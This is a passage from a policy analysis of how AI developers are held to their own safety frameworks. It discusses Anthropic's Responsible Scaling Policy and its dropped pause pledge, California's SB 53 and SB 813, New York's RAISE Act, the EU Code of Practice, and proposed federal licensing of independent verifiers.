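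Random assignment removes the reward for leniency most directly, but it leaves auditors knowing less about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. Returning auditors reported less in the garment audits, however, so longer assignments may be risky. Scholl raises a different problem, which is that random assignment would remove the competition for customers that supporters of licensed AI verifiers expect to produce better tests. A public authority could instead assign more work to verifiers with a record of accuracy, but it would first need a way to measure accuracy.

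Paying inspectors centrally keeps the companies they inspect from withholding their fees, but someone must then set those fees. The fee in Gujarat was nearly double the market price, and inspectors might have started inventing readings again if it had been lower.

Repeating a measurement works best when the thing measured is simple and doesn't change. The colleges could take another sample of wastewater ten days later, but nobody without access to Boeing's simulator data could have repeated its judgement about how pilots would react. People who recheck work also have to keep their plans secret. KPMG, one of the four remaining large accounting firms, hired former PCAOB employees who obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and its staff revised their work on some of them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

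Auditors are hard to punish because the public needs them. Andersen's clients left after its indictment in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that year, although the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. Large companies then had only four big firms to choose from. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying another big firm, and contrasts Andersen's fate with the $745,000 fine for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Gujarat researchers could impose a milder penalty every year. Auditors in the least accurate quarter kept working but earned a third less than those in the most accurate half. This gave the scheme the kind of intermediate penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needed.

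## AI companies' own safety frameworks and the first laws built on them, 2023 to early 2026

When the leading AI companies began to publish safety rules in 2023, American law set no danger limit for their models comparable to the state pollution limits that auditors in Gujarat used to check plants. Each company therefore chose its own danger level, test and remedy. By early 2026, California had made companies accountable for following their own rules, New York had passed a similar law, and the European Union had a code that went further.

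### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

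The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody created a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public whether companies were keeping them. There was also no penalty for breaking them.

Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Amazon and Meta joined the following May. It publishes technical reports on safety and gives its members a way to share information about risks. Unlike INPO, it does not send inspectors to its members.

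Critics objected to the whole approach at the time, when no American statute dealt specifically with frontier AI safety. In TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* (September 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier compared it to putting an axe murderer in charge of the murder laws. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi called the commitments vague and said it would be laughable to regulate drug companies this way.

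### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no test. For example, a company passed the test on "empowering" its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and described adequate resources or real authority for it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every test. They agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole group settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so the results describe the regime before any of the new laws.

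The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped its members, but they were also the large developers that the commitments fitted best. Some of the others hardly developed models and had few weights to protect.

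Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Labelling of AI-generated content scored 92%, partly because half the companies made no image or sound models and passed by default. Companies did much worse on protecting model weights, where the average score was about 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

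A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some other scoring was lenient. Meta passed the test on protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study cannot establish whether signing changed any company's behaviour, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their practices already suited the commitments.

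### Government testing by consent

OpenAI and Anthropic got their points for sharing information with the government because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, examine their models. The Trump administration reorganised the institute in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

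In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) accepts that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but denies that they are independent. The agreements are voluntary, the tests concentrate on national security, and CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. An executive order in June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement that lets some developers share models with the government before release.

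CAISI's testers are more independent than the boiler maker's engineer, because the AI company does not employ them or write their reports. But a company can refuse them access, and they cannot stop a release. Their findings therefore have consequences only if the company acts on them or another authority has the power to do so.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

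A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company tests whether a new model has crossed the threshold, for instance by asking it questions that a weapon maker would need answered.

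If the model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its safeguards for this threshold ASL-3. They include software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, checks on users who ask for exemptions, and better security against the theft of model weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide this together. They share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors.

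Testing has been much less clear-cut than the frameworks implied. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In doubtful cases like this, it has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

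In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a different threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It decided that the model had not, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's own employees made that judgement, and the company stood to lose if they found that the model had crossed the threshold.

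The company can also change its own framework. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small breaches of its policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. These changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic announced them itself, but no outsider had to approve them.

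### The bill California's governor vetoed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if their own safety framework allowed it.

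Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting and would apply strict standards to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

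The veto is weak evidence of political pre-emption. Newsom said he objected to the bill's design, and he did not cite the companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason. He also said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener returned the following year with a milder bill that drew on their work.

### The company writes the rules and the state enforces them

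Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

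California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and security. The company must also publish a report with each new model and send state officials confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

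The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Staff who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. This protection could matter more than the fine, since people working inside the Peach Bottom plant were the ones who told the regulator about the sleeping operators.

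No official has to approve a framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. The attorney general could act against a company whose framework did not address thresholds, but a company that addressed all ten subjects and set its thresholds too high for any model to reach would probably have complied. The law also makes ambitious promises riskier than vague ones, since a company can only be penalised for breaking its promises.

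SB 53 complicates the claim that voluntary schemes hold off legislation. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks, and gave the uneven quality of this reporting as a reason to make it compulsory. The voluntary practice therefore seems to have made the law easier to pass. But it may also have made the law weaker, by giving legislators a model in which companies set their own standards. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The veto of SB 1047, rather than the frameworks, could explain much of the legislators' caution.

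The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reports that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December also required a yearly audit by an independent third party. Hochul had made her approval conditional on changes. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

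Amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks, and that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

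Unlike California, New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The office has no explicit power to reject a framework before a company uses it, but its rules could make companies' duties more demanding as officials learn more. Neither state requires an outside audit of the framework, though Illinois and a draft federal bill have taken up that idea.

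### Europe's code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how a company can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

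A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, along with a report on each model. The company defines the levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. But the AI Act separately requires companies to reduce risk, so the Commission can find that a company has failed to do so even if it followed its framework. The Commission may then demand stronger safeguards or, in serious cases, the model's withdrawal. The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin only in August 2026.

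| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority can punish | A missing or broken framework, false statements, unreported incidents | Much the same, plus breaches of the new office's rules | Failure to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Can it reject a weak framework? | No, if the framework covers the required subjects | Not directly, though rules could demand more | Yes, if it leaves the legal duty unmet |
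| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |

The American laws resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no public authority approves the company's rules. European regulators don't formally approve the rules in advance either, but the Commission's power to demand more safety measures partly makes up for that. The fines also differ greatly. For the smallest company covered by SB 53's main duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

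### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If the company could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed this pledge.

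Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If one careful developer paused and the others carried on, it argued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that Washington had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for a single company. The highest security level in a RAND report, for example, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

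The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards in the first group and moves stronger protection against theft by governments to the second. It also adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and the published version omits important information.

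Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing such a model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It makes no such promise if it is in a close race with a careless rival. Commercial pressure to skimp on safety is likely to be greatest in that situation, although a pause by Anthropic alone would also do least to reduce the overall risk then.

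Anthropic's old pledge was never as firm as it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund trace the warning to a footnote that was narrow in 2023 and broader in the second version. They also say that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

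According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic going into "triage mode" because methods for controlling risk were not keeping up with the models. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The pledge had made such a release more damaging to the company's reputation, whereas a Risk Report in which it admits a high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They also argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Even so, they thought it better to drop the pledge openly than to keep one the company would not honour, and they saw real value in the new reports. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and,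 in most cases, decides what to redact.

Other companies have also retreated from safety pledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published its latest ranking of company practice. It graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, using public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

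Anthropic's rewrite cannot explain all of this. OpenAI had already added a clause to its framework in April 2025 letting it relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The grades reward policies and disclosure as well as results, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any model performs. But Anthropic's first place suggests that giving up the pledge did little harm to its standing relative to its competitors, most of which had promised less or retreated too. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last despite the EU's strict law. The Commission could not yet impose fines when the index appeared, so this is a poor test of the European approach.

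### Whether the new laws would have kept the pledge in place

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic changed its policy. The law allows a company to rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the same day. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework the law requires, the attorney general would have had no grounds to object when Anthropic removed it.

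The pledge may also have been outside the law's reach. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, legal requirements that differ from the policy's own aims are to be handled in other documents. Any company can likewise keep its more ambitious promises in a policy it calls voluntary. It would still be liable for materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could not safely advertise a pledge it had secretly decided to ignore.

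SB 53 would have mattered more if Anthropic had kept a pledge to pause in its legal framework and then broken it. The attorney general could have sought a penalty, and an employee who reported the breach would have had legal protection. But a company can avoid the penalty by revising its framework before breaking the pledge. The law therefore does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise, though it makes quiet breaches harder. New York's act would have had the same effect unless the new office had written stricter rules.

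A law with its own safety standard would have left Anthropic less freedom. Anthropic could have deleted the pledge, but SB 1047 would still have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A court could have judged that risk without relying on Anthropic's thresholds, although it would have faced the same ambiguous tests.

Much like the old pledge, the European code also allows signatories to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so this condition still applied to it in Europe after February 2026. Anthropic judges first whether the risks are acceptable, but the Commission can disagree.

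## Licensed private verifiers and the bargain over state law and liability, 2023 to 2026

California and New York require the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but neither state requires an outsider to check whether a framework is good enough. A government could hire inspectors to do this, but it would have to compete with the laboratories for people who understand the models. Several recent bills would instead have governments approve private organisations to do the checking. The first bill offered AI companies protection from lawsuits in return, and the later federal bills offer exemption from state law.

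### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that government decide the outcomes and leave the methods to private regulators. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. Government would license only those regulators whose methods looked capable of achieving the outcome. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Officials would supervise a few regulators instead of every company, and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients failed to achieve the outcome.

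Competition among private regulators is supposed to improve their methods. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the same accident rate will win customers, and one that wins customers by being lax will lose its licence. This works only if government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents.

It is much harder with rare catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clients of a careful regulator run a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careless one run a 1% chance. The probabilities that each regulator gets through ten years without a catastrophe are

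$$0.999^{10} \approx 0.990 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.904.$$

A decade without a disaster is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the careful regulator, so officials who wait for results will learn almost nothing until a disaster happens. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to save them from hiring.

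### Fathom's version in California

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private AI oversight, proposes a milder version, in which the verifiers are independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers. Fathom sponsored Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 in California. The bill concerned occupational therapy until McNerney replaced its text in March 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 813*, 2025). The new text called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations".

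Hadfield and Clark's plan requires companies to submit to a private regulator, whereas SB 813 let developers ignore the verifiers. A verifier could withdraw its certificate from a model that fell short, but it could not fine the developer or stop it from selling the model. To attract volunteers, the bill offered a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. If a model was already certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the certificate was a complete defence to a lawsuit, unless the claim was of intentional misconduct.

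The state attorney general would approve each verifier for three years, after reviewing its staff, its plan for testing models and its independence from the AI industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the committee's staff, found these controls weak because the attorney general could not modify a verifier's plan and verifiers would audit their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to work as a verifier, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, itself included, had the expertise to qualify.

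The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, complaining that it kept AI companies out of the bodies that would set standards for them. Trial lawyers and children's advocates opposed the safe harbour. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already treat a company's compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of care, so the safe harbour would make a difference mainly when the standard was poor.

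### One lawsuit with and without a safe harbour

A hypothetical case shows how certification can protect a developer from liability. An AI model controls the chlorine pump at a public swimming pool, and a verifier has certified it. An engineer at the developer then discovers that the model sometimes misreads a sensor. Fixing the fault would cost $100,000. The developer estimates a 10% chance that someone will be hurt, with damages of about $2 million, and decides not to fix it. Two months later, a swimmer inhales chlorine gas and sues for $2 million.

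Under ordinary negligence law, she has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. One well-known test asks whether the burden of a precaution, $B$, was smaller than the probability of harm, $p$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < pL, \quad \text{here} \quad \$100{,}000 < 0.1 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$200{,}000.$$

The developer fails the test. The swimmer's lawyers obtain the engineer's report before the trial, and the swimmer probably wins. A developer that expects this will fix the pump beforehand, because the repair costs half as much as the expected damages.

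Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer can defend itself by showing that its certificate was valid on the day of the accident. Ignoring a known fault is careless, perhaps reckless, but the developer did not mean to hurt anyone, so the swimmer probably gets nothing. The developer's expected cost of leaving the fault unfixed falls from $200,000 to the cost of bad publicity. The pool's owner could use the defence too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer.

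In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that protected only the developer. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. The bill contained this weaker protection by May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the pool case, the engineer's report would probably overturn the presumption. The swimmer would have to prove carelessness under ordinary law too, so the formal change is small. In practice, a jury might give the certificate more weight than it deserved, and a victim who could not obtain an internal report would struggle to rebut the presumption.

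The best argument for a safe harbour is that lawsuits deter less than the pool example suggests. Victims may not know which model harmed them, cases take years, and a small developer may have no money left to pay. If a verifier would have found the faulty sensor and insisted on a repair, the swimmer would be better off with the verifier than with the right to sue. But the March 2025 bill took away that right whether or not the verifier had done its job. A narrower safe harbour could lapse if the developer failed to disclose every fault it knew about.

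### What California enacted

The bill changed again before it passed. In January 2026 it would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The commission was still in the title of the June version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 no longer included the commission or the presumption of due care.

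The remaining law provides a way to recognise competent auditors. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them by January 2028. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

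Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If a developer does and the IVO finds a serious danger, the law requires neither of them to tell the state. The IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its own methods, governance and funding, not what it found at particular companies. In Bovens's terms, the law makes the IVOs, but not the AI companies, somewhat accountable to the state.

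The law handles lawsuits much as the consumer attorneys had asked. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. In the pool case, the developer could show the jury its audit, and the swimmer could still present the engineer's report.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Under the bill's 2025 version, registered auditors would have carried out audits required by other laws. A registry makes auditors easier to find and compare, but it does not by itself create demand for them.

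BSA, a software industry association, had objected to SB 813 in August on roughly these grounds. It wanted legislators to decide first where verification was needed, and feared that official approval would favour particular testing methods too early. The first complaint is fair, since California has built a system for approving inspectors without deciding what they must inspect. But training and approving competent auditors takes time, and a legislature that later wanted compulsory audits could use those already on the list. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a response to federal inaction. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits from 2028.

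### The fight over state law

While states were passing these laws, the federal government was trying to stop them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that also aimed to limit such laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

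The order did not displace any state law by itself. A federal statute or an agency rule based on one can do that, but a president's instructions to his own officials cannot. To block a state law, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicted with an existing federal law or interfered unconstitutionally with trade between states. A state can yield to the threat to its funding, however, even if no court has ruled against its law.

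Congress could pre-empt state AI laws by setting a floor, which would let states demand more safety but not less, or a ceiling, which would stop them from adding anything on the subjects it covers. Companies prefer a ceiling because they would then have one set of rules to follow, and fifty different audits of the same model would indeed waste money. But if the federal rules turned out to be weak, no state could add stronger ones. New York copied California's framework requirements, which also suggests that states can reduce the duplication themselves.

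### The June draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft that combined a ceiling with licensed verifiers. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate.

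A developer that refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or lied about its findings could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. IVOs would report to CAISI and would have to refer a breach of the law to prosecutors if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models of any size. They could still regulate what happened once a model was in use, and the draft expressly preserved people's right to sue under ordinary state law. Unless Congress acted, the bar on state laws and the federal rules on frameworks and IVOs would both expire after three years.

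### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day, and it was still pending there in early September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no expiry date for its duties or its limits on the states.

The bill classifies developers of frontier models by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it is following the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. Because a developer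 must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the IVOs. A developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. The Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, but if the Under Secretary then licensed no IVO, the duty would never begin.

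An IVO has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It could do this by comparing expected values. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $50 billion, and the model would pass if its benefits were worth $100 billion. A more profitable model could therefore be allowed to be more dangerous, even if the people who profited weren't the ones at risk. The bill doesn't require this calculation, and the Under Secretary's rules could require a stricter method.

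If an IVO finds, for example, that a laboratory's protection of its model weights is inadequate, it must send its report to the Under Secretary and the laboratory at the same time. The laboratory has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the laboratory must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover much of what the public would want to know. The Under Secretary, however, can see the full text and review whether the redactions go too far.

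The laboratory must describe what it intends to do, but the bill does not directly require it to make the repair. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for withholding the report or misrepresenting its response. It could also face enforcement action if its weak security breached the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Otherwise, the pressure to act comes mainly from publicity and the prospect of an emergency order.

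If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate breach could lead to ten years in prison. This is a much stronger government backstop than anything in SB 53. But it depends on one political appointee, because the bill bars the rest of the federal government, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

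| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use a licensed verifier | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | "Very large" frontier developers |
| Who licenses verifiers | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| After a bad finding | Loss of the certificate | No set consequence | Report to CAISI, and to prosecutors if a breach poses imminent danger | Report to Commerce, redacted publication, possible emergency order |
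| State laws | Unaffected | Unaffected | No laws on model development for three years | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date |
| Lawsuits against developers | Blocked, except for intentional misconduct | The audit counts as evidence | Still allowed | No special protection |

In all four versions the developer chooses the verifier and pays for the work.

### What states and victims would give up

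The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal rules.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether existing state laws would survive. If it means duties that a state adopts after the federal act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, much of both laws would be preempted, along with any state requirement for annual audits like the one in SB 315. A court would have to decide, and the companies would have good reason to argue for the broader reading. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers might survive either way,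 since it concerns what employees may disclose rather than what the company must. That matters because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, has no whistleblower protection.

The bill also leaves a gap below its computing threshold. Its duties apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but its limits on state law apply to AI models of any size. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not require developers of such models to disclose or audit the models' catastrophic risks, and no federal rule would require it either. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, although a given ability tends to need less computing over time as training methods become more efficient.

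The FRONTIER Act preserves more of victims' rights to sue than of states' power to regulate. It gives developers no safe harbour, so the swimmer could sue in the ordinary way. But it drops the June draft's explicit protection for remedies under the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices to include common-law duties. An AI company sued for testing a model badly could try the same argument. The exception for generally applicable laws would probably defeat that argument, though the June wording would have avoided the dispute.

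The verifiers do get a very wide safe harbour. If a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that a licensed IVO has assessed, victims cannot sue the IVO for negligence. They can sue only over death or serious injury, and only if they prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property because an IVO had lied in its report would have no claim against the IVO. The protection exists because a verifier with revenue of a few million dollars could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions, so without it there might be no verifiers. A cap on damages would also have made the risk insurable, while keeping careless verifiers liable up to the cap.

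### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

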